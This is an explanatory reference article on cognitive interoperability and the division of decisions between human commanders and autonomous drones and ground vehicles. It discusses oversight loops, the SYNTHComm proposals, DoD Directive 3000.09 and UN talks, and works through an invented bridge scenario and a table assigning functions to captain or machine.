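# Human-machine teaming and cognitive interoperability in military command of autonomous systems

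## What cognitive interoperability means

Armed forces are giving human commanders control of drones, ground robots and planning software, some of which do part of their work without step-by-step instructions. A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more of these partly autonomous machines, working on tasks that depend on each other. Cognitive interoperability is the degree to which the people and machines in a team can exchange goals, assessments, confidence and limits in forms that let each use and correct the other's work. For example, a drone that transmits only an object's position is sharing data. The exchange is cognitive if the drone also transmits how its software classified the object, on what grounds and with how much doubt, and if the software can accept a correction.

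The Atlantic Council (2023), a Washington think tank, urged the US Department of Defense to widen its definitions of human-machine teaming to cover AI agents without physical form, such as decision-support software. Under the wider definitions, a program that ranks routes for a supply column can be part of a team just as a drone can.

### Command, control and the loop

Command is the lawful authority to decide and give orders, with responsibility for the result. Control is the work of directing and monitoring how subordinates carry out those orders. Soldiers usually combine the two as "command and control", or C2, but the difference matters when machines are involved, because a commander can delegate parts of control to a machine and keep command. *Cognitive Superiority* (Norlander, 2026) follows Pigeau and McCann in holding that only humans command, while both people and machines can control.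 For example, an autopilot that holds a drone at 120 metres controls the drone but does not command it.

Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a senior officer states what the force must achieve and why, and leaves subordinates to choose how. The method depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when orders no longer fit the situation. If a bridge is destroyed, a lieutenant who knows that the aim is to reach the far bank by dawn can look for a ford without asking. Two officers can work like this because they share training, vocabulary and a great deal of background that neither has to state. How much of that background a machine can take in is an open question. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, judged that current systems could not yet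 accurately interpret intent. They reported no experiment to test this, and the systems have improved a good deal since.

The common shorthand for human involvement is a loop. A person in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, an in-the-loop system waits and an on-the-loop system goes ahead. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Annett and Giordano add a person "near the loop", who lets the machine work within a set niche and moves into or onto the loop as needed. They also complain that there is no clear standard for how much involvement is enough.

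A person's position in the loop reveals little about what that person understands. An officer in the loop can approve forty strikes in a morning without grasping the grounds for any of them. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, try to close this gap by defining meaningful human involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's outputs, either at the point of decision or through authority over its design. This definition is broad enough that an engineer who set the software's limits a year earlier could satisfy it, even with nobody monitoring the system in operation. Still, understanding and challenging both require person and machine to exchange more than a yes or a no.

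### One message in four layers

Engineers use "interoperability" in a narrow sense. The standard ISO/IEC 24765, quoted in *Blurring Lines Between Technical and Cognitive Interoperability* (2017), requires that two or more systems can exchange information and use it. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Interoperability* (2024) describes something broader, the ability to act together coherently, effectively and efficiently to achieve allied objectives. Much can go wrong between a message arriving and a force acting well together, even when the message is as short as this report from a drone to a commander's tablet: "Vehicle, hostile, north end of the bridge."

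The radios have to connect. Frequency, encryption and signal strength must all match, or nothing arrives.

The data formats also have to match. The tablet's software requires an object type, a status, a position and a time, in a set order and in set units. If the drone reports its position in one coordinate system and the tablet reads it in another, the commander sees a normal-looking red symbol in the wrong place.

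The commander and the drone's software then have to give "hostile" the same meaning. The software may apply the word to any vehicle that resembles an enemy model, while the commander's rules may reserve it for a vehicle whose crew has attacked or is about to. A message can then arrive intact and be read correctly by software, but still mislead the commander. *Intellectual Interoperability* (Schatz and Buchanan, 2026) reports a similar problem among human allies, who may share a language but act on different readings of one directive. It describes what they lack as "shared semantic understanding", a term from the Hungarian military professor Sándor Munk. In the Naval Postgraduate School's *Semantic Coherence*, researchers observe that robots also come with differing "command dialects", and they are looking for a concise naval "signal book" that would make the meaning of messages consistent.

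The cognitive layer sits on top of these and lets each side find out what the other's judgement is based on and how sure it is. For example, the software might match the truck's outline and warm engine to an enemy type with 70 per cent confidence, while dust hides any markings. The commander knows that a neighbouring unit captured two trucks of that type yesterday. Neither piece of knowledge is much use alone, but together they change the answer. To combine them, the software must give the grounds for its label, and the commander must be able to tell it that captured trucks of this type are in the area, so that the next classification takes this into account. Designers can easily forget the commander's input and build a screen that explains the machine's output well but accepts only "approve" or "reject".

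Machines also need this layer between themselves. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, a 2019 paper on coordinating forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, treats reconnaissance as the shared work of people, neural networks and logic-based programs. It calls for the neural networks to pass on "uncertainty-aware" representations of their findings, so that the logic-based programs can reason with them. At the bridge, if a planning program stores the drone's 70 per cent only as "hostile", the uncertainty is lost before anyone looks at the screen.

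These four layers are a teaching device, and military doctrine uses different categories. According to *Human Interoperability Through Professional Military Education* (Bendiksen, 2025), NATO doctrine distinguishes technical, procedural and human interoperability. Human interoperability is the trust, shared understanding and compatible ways of thinking that let multinational forces act as one. Radios and formats are technical, while an agreed use of "hostile" is partly procedural and partly human. An exchange of reasons and doubts between an officer and software has no obvious place in this scheme, because human interoperability concerns how people work with each other.

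Not every exchange needs the cognitive layer. *Blurring Lines* points out that people who do not understand the information crossing an interface can still benefit from its use, as airline passengers do whenever the autopilot is flying. A commander, unlike a passenger, has to correct the machine when it errs and answer for what it does.

### Where the phrase comes from

The fullest definition of cognitive interoperability comes from information science, in work on research databases. In *Towards a Rosetta Stone for (meta)data*, Vogt and colleagues (2023) proposed adding a cognitive layer to the technical, semantic, organisational and legal layers in the interoperability framework of the European Open Science Cloud, a project for sharing scientific data. They took their wording from an earlier paper, which defines cognitive interoperability as a characteristic of information systems that communicate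 their contents to human users as efficiently as possible. Such systems give users tools for getting an overview, finding what they want and moving between related items, taking account of how human minds work. The definition also covers how easily developers can implement the system and operators can manage it.

Vogt and colleagues give the example of an apple's weight. A person can read "this apple weighs 212.45 grams", with a margin of error, and understand it. To reason with the same fact, a computer needs every implied relation spelled out: that there is an object, that it has a quality called weight, that somebody measured this quality, that the measurement has a value, and that the value has a unit. The resulting diagram is dense and hard to follow. As a representation becomes better suited to machines, it becomes more complex and less useful to people. Vogt and colleagues therefore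 propose separating storage from display, so that the machine keeps the full representation and the person sees a simplified one. They present this as groundwork for a system still to be built and tested.

Two of their ideas apply well to command. The first is that interoperability comes in degrees, so two datasets are more interoperable the more operations a program can apply to both. The second is that what suits the machine can conflict with what suits the person. Their remedy for this conflict applies less well, because it assumes that somebody knows in advance which details a human reader can do without. That assumption is fairly safe for apples, but at the bridge somebody might decide that the dust hiding the truck's markings belonged only in the machine's log. The definition also deals mostly with what passes from system to user, and the system it describes stores information but does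 not act on it. It does not account for a commander's goals or for a person telling the machine that it is wrong.

The earliest dated use of "cognitive interoperability" found is in the title of *Blurring Lines*, a civilian article from 2017. Military writers had discussed the same concern long before, under other names. Schatz and Buchanan trace it to the 1990s, when the Gulf War exposed poor links between forces and NATO began working with armies trained in Soviet doctrine. The barriers to working with those armies proved more conceptual than technical. Analysts of the accession of Czechia, Hungary and Poland in 1999 wrote of "intellectual interoperability", a term Schatz and Buchanan use to mean thinking similarly enough to cooperate. All of this is about people, as is the only military work found with "cognitive interoperability" in its title, an undated thesis called *Roadblocks and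 gateways in the human domain*. It examines senior officers of allied forces during a combined exercise to identify what helps or hinders a common way of thinking.

Writers on military AI use different names for similar ideas. The phrase "cognitive interoperability" appears in none of five essays that Annett and Giordano, both of the US National Defense University, published between September 2025 and August 2026. The closest they come is a call for a common lexicon across the US military, its allies and the defence industry, and the expression "synchronized cognition" in Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*. Norlander writes of joint cognitive systems. C2COE, NATO's centre of excellence for command and control, has published a study of "cognitive collaboration" between people and AI-enabled systems.

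A search found no NATO or US doctrinal definition of cognitive interoperability. One may exist in a glossary, but no author discussed here cites it. The opening definition is therefore this reference's own working definition. It keeps Vogt and colleagues' idea that interoperability is a matter of degree and their attention to human minds, and it adds two-way exchange and the power to correct.

### The theory underneath

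Psychologists explain good teamwork partly by shared mental models. A mental model is a person's understanding of how something behaves, good enough to predict what it will do next, and teammates whose models overlap can anticipate one another with little talk. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army, gives two military examples: a small unit in which soldiers recognise one another in the dark by silhouette and gait, and a staff that has absorbed its commander's style over time. Such models develop through long acquaintance, and it is not obvious what would replace that for a machine that is new to the team and changes with each software update. *Human-AI Common Ground for Training and Operations* (Lynn, Latiff and colleagues, 2024) uses a related idea, "common ground", meaning congruent knowledge, beliefs and assumptions about a team's objectives, context and capabilities.

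Teaching also helps human teams. Bendiksen argues that simple schemes from staff colleges, such as "ends, ways, means" (matching goals to methods and resources), give officers from different countries a common way to reason. The argument is conceptual, and Bendiksen did not observe officers using the schemes. The evidence is thinner still for teams with machines, because researchers have not agreed on terms or good measures. This makes it hard to test a claim that a person and a program "share a mental model". Identical models would also be the wrong goal. Schatz and Buchanan insist that intellectual interoperability includes ways to disagree. This matters even more with machines, because a machine that reproduced all its commander's assumptions would be useless as a check on them.

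The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins took a different approach, watching navigation teams at work on US Navy ships. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks and reported them by telephone, while others wrote the numbers down and drew lines on a chart to find the ship's position where they crossed. No one sailor performed the whole calculation, and the chart did part of it by keeping the lines in place. Hutchins called this distributed cognition. It implies that a team can make a mistake even when each member and instrument works properly, because the fault can lie in the handover between them, as when the 70 per cent became a bare "hostile".

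Unlike a chart, which does not choose what to plot, a drone may choose where to look. The theory of joint cognitive systems treats such a machine and the person working with it as one system that has to keep a situation under control. *AI as Part of Self* (2026), a position paper, groups this theory with distributed cognition because both describe thinking as spread across agents and artefacts. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) goes further and describes an AI system as a cognitive agent that interacts with a human one, as when a driver and onboard software drive a car together, but it insists that the human keeps the leading role. If the person and machine form one system, then testing the software alone tests the wrong thing. Pfaff's *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) and its notion of "cognitive fit" start from the same point.

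Norlander makes the most ambitious argument, starting from the law of requisite variety, which the British cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby stated in 1956. The law says that a regulator needs at least as much variety as the system it regulates. Suppose the world can produce $D$ different disturbances, the regulator has $R$ different responses, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then bring at most one disturbance to a given outcome, so all the responses together can bring at most $R$ disturbances to it, and there must be at least $D/R$ distinct outcomes. With twelve disturbances and three responses, at least four outcomes remain. The regulator needs twelve responses to bring every disturbance to the same outcome.

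Norlander applies this to present systems, most of which work by "orchestration", the coordination of fixed components within a set of situations that designers listed beforehand. When war produces a situation that nobody listed, Norlander argues, an orchestrated system forces the new data into its old categories, acts on the mistake and fails. Norlander also cites Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and concludes that only systems able to revise their own model of the world can cope. People and adaptive machines, joined in one cognitive system, would supply the missing variety.

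The counting is correct, but it does not fully support the conclusion. Ashby's law sets a minimum number of responses and cannot show that an adaptive machine's extra responses will be good ones. The minimum also depends on how strictly the commander defines success. If any of four outcomes is acceptable, three responses may suffice against twelve disturbances, and a rule-based machine may be adequate. Norlander's claim that rule-based systems will fail catastrophically in such conditions is a prediction from theory, unsupported by any trial. The paper also overlooks that the commander is a regulator too, and that the machines are among the things to regulate. Ashby's law is therefore as much a reason to limit machines' adaptation as to allow it, because a machine that adapts in more ways presents its commander with more variety, and the commander then needs either more responses or tighter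 limits on the machine.

### Tool or teammate

Some people will object to the word "team" because a drone has no stake in the mission, makes no promises and cannot be court-martialled. On this view, a drone is a tool, like a rifle, and calling it a teammate is harmful because soldiers may trust software as they trust comrades, and blame may shift away from the people who built, bought and used it.

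The literature gives this objection some support. Norlander describes human operators and technological artefacts as co-equal components of a system, yet reserves command to humans in the same paper. The paper also adopts a definition of autonomy as technology able to work with people as teammates, which settles the dispute by definition. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano want AI to become a true operational partner, more than a "mere tool". *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) uses the phrase "insubordination by algorithm" for cases where a system does something unforeseen that exceeds its commander's intent. But insubordination is a refusal by someone who owes obedience, and a program that behaves unexpectedly has not refused anything. The useful questions are who set its limits and who tested it.

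Defenders of the word "team" reply that it can describe how tasks depend on each other without claiming anything about the character of those doing them. Unlike a rifle, which stays where its owner points it, a ground vehicle that picks its own route ends up somewhere the commander did not specify. The commander's next order has to account for the vehicle's position, and the vehicle's next route depends on that order. The two must therefore coordinate, whatever anyone calls them, and a designer who thinks only of tools may leave out the means of doing so. This argument seems right about design, but mutual dependence does not make the parties equal or give the machine a share of the blame.

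In their essay on autonomous AI in armed conflict, Annett and Giordano suggest specifying which functions of a system are autonomous, and within what limits, rather than calling the whole system autonomous because one function is. A vehicle may steer itself, for example, but have no part in deciding what it fires at. Much of the disagreement over "tool" and "teammate" goes away when systems are described function by function.

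### An invented example

An invented case, with invented numbers, will help test the ideas and proposals that follow. A captain must keep a bridge open until a relief convoy crosses at dusk, without harming the people leaving a village on the north bank. The captain has six reconnaissance drones, which search the valley and classify what they see, and two armed ground vehicles on the south bank, whose software can propose a target. An enemy jammer disrupts the radio link, so messages arrive late, in pieces or not at all. At four in the afternoon, one of the drones sends the report about the truck. A ground vehicle's software proposes to engage, with 40 seconds between the proposal and firing.

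Those 40 seconds have to cover sending the proposal to the captain, the captain's reading and thinking, and sending the answer back. If jamming delays the message by 15 seconds, 25 remain for everything else. If the captain doesn't answer, an in-the-loop vehicle holds its fire and an on-the-loop vehicle shoots. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* presents the move from one operator per machine to one operator for many as a relief, because it frees the commander to think about larger questions. That may be true when little is happening, but with eight machines reporting at once over a bad link, the captain could have less attention to spare than a pilot flying one drone by hand.

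Such a team is designed to preserve three things, and the captain can lose any one of them while keeping the others. Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. If three of the drones lose their network connection, the map still shows their last reports, so the captain may see the truck but miss the families walking behind it.

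Command authority is a commander's effective power to set, change and stop what a force does, which the formal right to command does not provide on its own. The captain may know exactly what is on the bridge and have every right to order the vehicle to hold its fire, but lack a working link to send the order. A commander can also lose authority while the radios are working. Annett and Giordano argue in Breaking Defense that a request for approval comes too late if software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets, because little is left to choose. They propose building the commander's authority into the software beforehand, an approach they call SYNTHComm.

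Moral authority is the standing to make a decision about the use of force and to answer for it. Suppose the link is clear, the picture is complete and the stop button works. The vehicle's software can display the matched outline, the engine heat and the 70 per cent figure. These help the captain judge whether the truck belongs to the enemy, but they do not settle whether to fire on it while a village is emptying onto the same road. Annett and Giordano say of explainable AI that tracing an output to its data does not explain the ethical judgement about whether and why to act. The captain has to make that judgement in less than 40 seconds.

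## Deciding which decisions a machine may take

Nobody could make every judgement about the truck in 40 seconds, but the captain does not have to, because most of the choices that lead to a shot come earlier. A staff can decide beforehand who will make each one.

One workable procedure starts by listing every task in the mission. The tasks have to be small. "Find the enemy" is too broad because it includes choosing where to look, flying there, noticing an object, classifying it, and judging whether the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may shoot) allow treating it as hostile. A machine may be good at four of these and unfit for the fifth. The staff then assesses how reversible, urgent, lethal and easy to check each task is.

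The time needed to undo a decision is a good measure of its reversibility. A drone that searches the wrong wood can turn round with the loss of five minutes, but nobody can undo a shot.

Whether a person has time to decide depends on the radio link as well as on the enemy. If $T$ is the time available, $d$ the total delay on the link and $h$ the time a person needs to read and think, the person can decide only when $d + h \le T$. When $d + h > T$, the commander can let the machine decide, authorise the action in advance under stated conditions, or accept that it will not happen.

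A function that does no direct harm can still be lethal. If software misclassifies a truck and a weapon acts on the error, people can die. Checkability means that a person can compare the machine's output with independent evidence in the time available. A person can easily check a route on a map at a glance, but not software's label for a truck behind a cloud of dust.

Functions that are reversible, harmless and checkable can go to the machine, however urgent they are, while irreversible and lethal ones go to a person. Many of the rest need both, and the staff then has to write down who prevails when they disagree. Lethal functions that are hard to check are the difficult ones, because handing one to a person helps only if the person has something besides the machine's output to judge by. If a captain sees only "hostile, 70 per cent" and a button, it may be sensible for neither the captain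 nor the machine to decide until a second drone has looked.

The division can change over time. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the term "flexible autonomy" for automation whose level can vary over time for different functions. A staff might let the drones choose their own search areas when the valley is quiet and take that choice back when the village starts to empty. There is still little evidence on when to switch. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* describes a simulation built to study how such shifts should depend on workload, fatigue, trust and other factors, and reports first data from a pilot study. Each switch also means the captain has to keep track of who is now deciding what.

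### Functions, not whole systems

The procedure assesses each function separately because one machine performs many functions, and the answers to the four questions differ greatly between them. A label such as "autonomous vehicle" hides these differences. The name of the technology, such as "drone" or "AI", is no better a guide. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that some military drones leave all targeting to a human operator and that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

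According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US military also bases its definitions on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. In a 2018 paper quoted in the primer, the US government said that the right level of human judgement can differ even between functions of a single weapon.

However, functions affect one another. If the drone's software labels the truck and the captain decides whether to fire, the label partly determines the captain's decision, because the captain starts from it. A list of functions therefore needs to note which others depend on each one. Without these notes, a staff can formally assign every lethal decision to humans and still let software determine most of them.

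### How SYNTHComm divides the work

Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm) is Annett and Giordano's most developed proposal for dividing decisions between humans and machines. The September 2025 version gives machines more latitude in tasks such as gathering intelligence and classifying sensor data, but requires immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets.

The performance standards call for live diagnostics, decision paths that people can follow, and measures of how precise the system's inferences are, how fast it responds, how well it adapts and how it recovers from faults. The measures should also show whether outputs stay within legal and ethical limits. Annett and Giordano justify these requirements by arguing that a commander who cannot audit a system can only watch it. The standards set no thresholds, such as how precise a system that labels trucks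 must be, so an official could not yet write a purchase contract from them.

The correction mechanisms include software that predicts errors, automatic reconfiguration, procedures for human intervention and cutoffs that end a mission. Every anomaly must produce a signal that a person can recognise in time to act. At the bridge, the vehicle should report a dust-covered camera when the dust settles, not in the middle of the 40 seconds.

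Oversight has three tiers: designers write the system's basic logic, operational commanders set the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries, and field supervisors stay in live contact with the machine and can override or halt it. An archive records what the system did and what its operators told it, so that investigators can later reconstruct the sequence of events. The tiers are easy to tell apart in a large headquarters, but in a small unit one person may fill two of them. A captain at a bridge, for example, both sets the afternoon's limits and supervises the machines, so nobody else is nearby to notice a badly chosen limit.

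In April 2026 Annett and Giordano added a scale of five levels of autonomy. For each level, they give a human role, a risk and the form of engagement they think the level requires.

| Level | What the machine does | What people do | Main risk | Engagement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decide directly | Overconfidence in the output | Interpret and validate outputs |
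| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts, shapes plans | Decide, relying partly on the machine | Fewer options, early bias | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Watch and intervene | Passive watching; machine action comes to seem normal | Fixed intervention points and enforced reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within a set mission | Design and authorise beforehand | Responsibility spreads over many people | Built-in ethical limits and clear accountability |
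| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself in complex surroundings | Oversee strategy, away from the moment of action | Escalation, unclear command, doubt over who caused what | Institutional control, testing before use, limits in doctrine |

The scale is useful for showing how human judgement moves from the moment of action back into design and authorisation as machines do more. But it grades whole systems, which Annett and Giordano had warned against seven months earlier. The ground vehicle would be at level 4 when it steers and level 2 when it proposes a target, so a single grade would be wrong about one of the two. The scale fits their earlier essay better if it grades each function separately. Firing then cannot be at level 4 or 5, because people must approve every engagement.

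Annett and Giordano also argue that risk grows when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. This implies that good design could make a highly autonomous system safe enough. But on their scale, engagement at the moment of action weakens with every step up in autonomy, and they offer no data to separate the two effects.

### The same division in planning

*A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) applies SYNTHComm to the US Army's Military Decision-Making Process, its standard method for turning a mission into orders. The paper defines complementary roles for commanders, staffs and AI-enabled systems at each of the seven steps. The staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops possible courses of action, war-games them and compares them. The commander then approves one, and the staff produces and distributes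 the orders. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024) predicts that headquarters will have to do all this in less and less time, for example to exploit a brief opening.

Planning suits machines better than making urgent decisions on a ship's bridge. Staff may have hours to work, an officer can check a fuel estimate against another source, and a bad draft can be thrown away. Planning can still have lethal consequences through the orders that follow.

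Murray and colleagues explain the principle behind their division in an August 2026 essay, using the military cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one observes), deciding and acting. They say machines currently collect and process data at the start of the cycle and carry out orders at the end, while people work continuously in between. Because the staff samples the outside world only at the boundaries between stages, its assessment can be out of date before anyone acts on it. They would instead have people supervise the whole cycle and set the intent, the parameters and the criteria for engagement, while machines observe, orient and act at their own speed, sampling the world continuously. People would take direct control only for the decision.

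This would probably keep the picture more up to date, but it also leaves the machine to orient, which means settling what the situation is and which responses look possible. The equivalent step in the Army's process is developing courses of action. If software generates forty and shows the commander three, the commander still chooses, but only from the three that the software has not already ruled out.

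### Does the final approval come too late?

In Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano call the usual safeguard, that no machine may use lethal force without human approval, a solution "as obvious as it is wrong". In April they had described how software ranks, frames and filters information before a person sees it, and so partly determines a decision that remains formally human.

The afternoon at the bridge shows how. At three o'clock, planning software sends most of the drones up the north road and keeps both ground vehicles on the south bank, where the cover is better. A little later it ranks reports of vehicles above reports of people on foot. Each choice is reasonable, and the captain could reverse any of them. At four the proposal to engage arrives, and the captain can say yes or no. If the software has made five such choices, with two options each, the afternoon could have gone in $2^5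 = 32$ ways, but the captain now has only two options.

One of the lost options was to park a ground vehicle across the road at the north end, to stop the truck so that someone could look at it. Suppose that crossing the bridge takes six minutes. The deadline was 4:00:40, so that option was lost at 3:54:40. An option that takes $r$ minutes to put in place is lost $r$ minutes before the deadline, and a request for the captain's decision has to arrive $d + h$ before that to leave time for an answer. The claim that approval comes too late therefore holds only for some options, and a staff can work out which.

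This is not true of the most important option, which is not to fire. If the label is wrong, a refusal at four o'clock still saves the people in and around the truck. The earlier choices have made refusal riskier, because the truck may be hostile and nothing else is now in place to stop it, but refusal is still possible. Annett and Giordano's argument shows that a final approval is not enough, but not that a force can do without one.

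This kind of narrowing also predates software. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, observe that commanders already depend heavily on staffs to process information and recommend actions. Armies manage this dependence with briefings. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry it out, so the commander can correct them before they act. These methods can fail too. In 2015 US forces mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban target and bombed it, killing 42 people. Madison and colleagues attribute the mistake to inadequate intelligence and poor communication, both of which preceded the strike.

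Software could plausibly be worse than a staff because it is faster or because there is no one to question, but the evidence is weak and the size of the effect is unknown. Annett and Giordano write that early decision-support tools in intelligence and reconnaissance have already narrowed the options people perceive, but they cite no study. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, discuss the US Army's experiments with generative AI in planning and describe its true effect on human thinking as unexplored.

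### The case for requiring approval anyway

The best reason to keep a mandatory human approval is that it comes last. Limits that a commander wrote at noon cover only what the commander foresaw then, and may not account for families who set out at half past three. The law also requires judgements about the particular attack, including whether the expected harm to civilians is disproportionate. Annett and Giordano made this case in 2025, conceding that human involvement causes delay but arguing that the delay allows better discernment.

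Their further claim, that only human reasoning can assess proportionality, is harder to defend as a permanent limit of software. The case for human approval does not depend on it. Even if a program estimated civilian harm more accurately than a tired captain, the captain might know something the program could not sense, such as that two trucks were captured yesterday.

Human approval provides control only to the extent that the person approving understands the situation. According to Madison and colleagues, a widely used premise in the debate on "meaningful human control" is that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without awareness of the situation, does not count as control. Nobody can approve every intermediate step, and trying to would sacrifice the speed for which the force bought the machines. A sensible compromise is to ask for approval of each attack and of the few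 earlier choices that would rule out an option the commander might want.

SYNTHComm amounts to this compromise in some essays but not in others. In September 2025, target designation and engagement needed human approval. In April 2026, the model included mandatory human checkpoints wherever a situation escalated past a defined threshold. In May, Breaking Defense carried a version that moves control from "episodic intervention to persistent governance". Authority is written into the software's limits and weightings and applied continuously, as an alternative to halting the machine to ask a human. By August, Murray and colleagues had again placed direct human control at the point of decision, and they called giving that up an unacceptable exchange.

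These positions can be combined by having built-in limits govern every function at all times while a person still approves each attack. This is probably the strongest form of the proposal, but it does not appear in the essays. The difference between the positions would matter if a manufacturer offered a ground vehicle that fires without a person's approval, within limits a commander set that morning. The May essay seems to allow such a vehicle, while those of September 2025 and August 2026 rule it out.

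### The legal minimum

US policy does not resolve the matter either. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The January 2023 version was still the latest when the Congressional Research Service updated its primer in March 2026. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the department can revise it, but it must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days.

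The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service explains that "human judgment" covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not have to mean manual control of it. Annett and Giordano write that the directive mandates human involvement in all engagements, which is true only if involvement includes decisions people made before the engagement began.

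The directive also requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator, or else break off or ask for further input. Its interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at equipment and not at people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approvals for urgent military need.

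If the captain's force were American, a single software setting could change which of these rules applied. A ground vehicle that can fire only after the captain has chosen or approved the target would probably count as semi-autonomous. If it also had a mode in which it fired when the captain did not respond, the senior review would apply even if nobody ever used that mode, because the directive covers weapons that have both modes. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the drones. That exclusion makes sense for a drone operating alone, but less so here, because a label the drone assigns may lead to a shot.

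The word "appropriate" has drawn steady criticism. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision kept the 2012 text's ambiguity. The US government had defended this flexibility in its 2018 paper, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. Both points are fair, and few designs could clearly fail the resulting standard. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard more specific in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the phrase into law and require human supervision, a means of stopping the system, a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. An inspector could check for each of these requirements.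 The draft would also prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Allies word their standards for human involvement differently. The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, quotes "appropriate human oversight" as the British standard and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" as NATO's. An American and a British officer who share a system might reasonably disagree about whether it complies.

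International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, but it has no dedicated rule on how much of this a machine may do. Governments moved slightly closer to such a rule on 21 November 2026, at a Geneva review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

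Countries at UN talks agreed to "develop" an international pact on autonomous weapons after some delegations rejected the stronger verb "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks* reports that Washington had proposed five more years of work towards a nonbinding text. It also notes that the convention's decisions need the agreement of every member, which gives each opponent a veto. The Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. For now, armies rely on national policy and on the division of work their own staffs draw up.

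### Dividing the work at the bridge

The table applies the procedure to the captain's mission. "Indirectly" means that a mistake could kill by misleading a later function.

| Function | Reversible? | Time available | Lethal if wrong? | Checkable? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the mission's aim and the limits on force | Yes, until someone acts | Hours | Indirectly | Yes | Captain |
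| Fly the drones and avoid obstacles | Mostly | Seconds | Rarely | Yes | Machine |
| Choose where the drones search | Yes | Minutes | Indirectly | Yes, on the map | Machine, within areas the captain sets |
| Route messages around the jamming | Yes | Seconds | Indirectly | Partly | Machine |
| Classify a vehicle | Yes, until someone acts | Seconds | Indirectly | Poorly, in dust | Both: machine labels, captain can correct |
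| Spot civilians and mark no-fire areas | Yes | Seconds | Indirectly | Partly | Both: either can add an area, only the captain can remove one |
| Rank reports for the captain | Yes, if someone notices | Seconds | Indirectly | Only with the full list | Both: machine ranks, captain sets what always comes first |
| Drive the ground vehicles on the south bank | Yes | Minutes | Rarely | Yes | Machine |
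| Block the north road or leave it open | In six minutes | Minutes | Indirectly | Yes | Captain |
| Propose a target | Yes | Seconds | Indirectly | Partly | Machine |
| Judge a vehicle hostile under the rules | Not after a shot | 40 seconds | Yes | Partly | Captain |
| Approve an attack | No | 40 seconds | Yes | Partly | Captain |
| Aim and fire after approval | No | Seconds | Yes | Barely | Machine, at that target only, until the approval expires |
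| Hold or cease fire | Yes | Seconds | Sometimes | Yes | Either |
| Send the convoy across | With difficulty | Minutes | Yes | Partly | Captain |
| Assess the result of an attack | Yes | Minutes | Indirectly | Partly | Both: machine reports, captain judges |
| Record data and decisions | Not if lost | Continuous | No | Yes, later | Machine |

Some of these entries are debatable. The rule for no-fire areas deliberately treats adding and removing them differently, because a machine that wrongly removes one may get a family killed, while wrongly adding one loses the captain a chance to shoot. The captain also makes the choice about the north road, because it takes six minutes to undo and rules out the only way of stopping the truck without shooting at it. Many staffs would leave that choice to the planning software because it looks like routine driving.

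Judging the truck hostile and approving an attack on it are separate entries, since a hostile truck is not automatically one to attack. The machine aims and fires, even though these steps are lethal and irreversible, because the captain has already made the decision and steadier aim puts fewer bystanders at risk. The approval has to expire quickly, or the vehicle might act on it after the families have caught up with the truck.

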